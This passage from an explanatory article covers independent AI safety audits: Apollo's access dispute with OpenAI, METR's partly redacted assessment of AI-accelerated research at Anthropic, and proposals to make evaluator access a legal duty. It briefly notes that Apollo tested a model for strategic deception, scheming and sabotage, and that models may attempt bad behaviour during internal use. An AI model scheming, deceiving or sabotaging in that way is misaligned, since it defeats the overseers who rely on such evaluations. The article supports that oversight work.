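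Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

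OpenAI's announcement had offered "selected" models and training records for the first stage, so the company could argue that it had never promised everything at once. Chen's reference to "initial" access suggests that more could follow. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right about the consequence. One part of a training run might show whether that part rewarded bad behaviour, but not whether models had attempted any during months of internal use.

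The dispute was unresolved in early December. Apollo could complain publicly, which Labenz could not easily do when he had doubts about the testing of GPT-4, but it still had no way to make OpenAI grant the access.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This assessment raised a different problem, because METR saw important evidence that it could not show readers. As NPR explains, some people in the field fear *recursive self-improvement*, in which companies use AI to build ever more powerful AI without human help.

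In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks. The estimated rate was about double the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

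That is a legitimate concern, since details of how Anthropic had accelerated its work could help a less careful company. The redactions would also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outside readers cannot tell how far each reason applied. They also cannot check METR's estimate against the strongest evidence for it.

Apollo Research argues that an independent evaluator can help in this situation by reviewing sensitive material and publishing only the conclusion. This requires readers to trust the evaluator, and METR gave them some reason to. It disclosed how important the redacted evidence was, much as Charnock and colleagues recommend. In a separate review that month, METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the redactions did not prevent it from publishing an unwelcome conclusion.

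On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The timing suggests that the assessment may have influenced the decision, but does not establish it.

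### Whether to make it compulsory

In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should require evaluators inside frontier laboratories. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry controls its own regulation and uses it to benefit itself, for example by burdening smaller competitors.

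The charge has some basis. Anthropic has already hosted METR and promised to do more, so a legal requirement might cost it less than it would cost a company that has never let an evaluator in. Secure offices, background checks and staff time would also burden a small developer more. A law could reduce this problem by applying only to the companies with the most capable models.

Voluntary assessments are unfair to the developers that allow them. Charnock and colleagues point out that inviting evaluators exposes a developer to bad publicity and lawsuits that it could avoid by keeping them out. This could lead careful companies to offer less access. The argument for a legal duty to give evaluators access does not depend on whether Anthropic would benefit from it. The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI strengthens that argument, because an evaluator with a legal right of access would have somewhere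 to take its complaint.

According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight because it thinks the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. It argues that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside evaluators such as Apollo. That argument is weaker if Apollo cannot get enough access to reach a conclusion.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. California's law requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Neither requirement gives outside evaluators the employee-like access that Altman promised.

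### What happened to the domain experts

In 2022 OpenAI recruited chemists, lawyers and teachers individually to test GPT-4. By 2026 specialist organisations were doing some of the most prominent outside testing. Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier versions, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. SecureBio's scientists covered biology. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI also credits the American and British government institutes with improvements to its systems. The institutes had assessed its models' capabilities and its safeguards against biological misuse.

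Anthropic has also continued to use biologists, including those who wrote laboratory protocols in its trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Those biologists were participants in an experiment, whereas GPT-4's testers had been free to look for faults nobody had listed.

Unlike a temporary panel, an organisation can repeat its tests on each new model, develop its own methods and publish under its own name. But these organisations concentrate on deception, weapons and cyberattacks, where a failure could be catastrophic. OpenAI's first four embedded projects are even narrower, since all concern alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. Developers may still consult lawyers, teachers and Farsi speakers about their products, but none of the four projects brings them inside the company.
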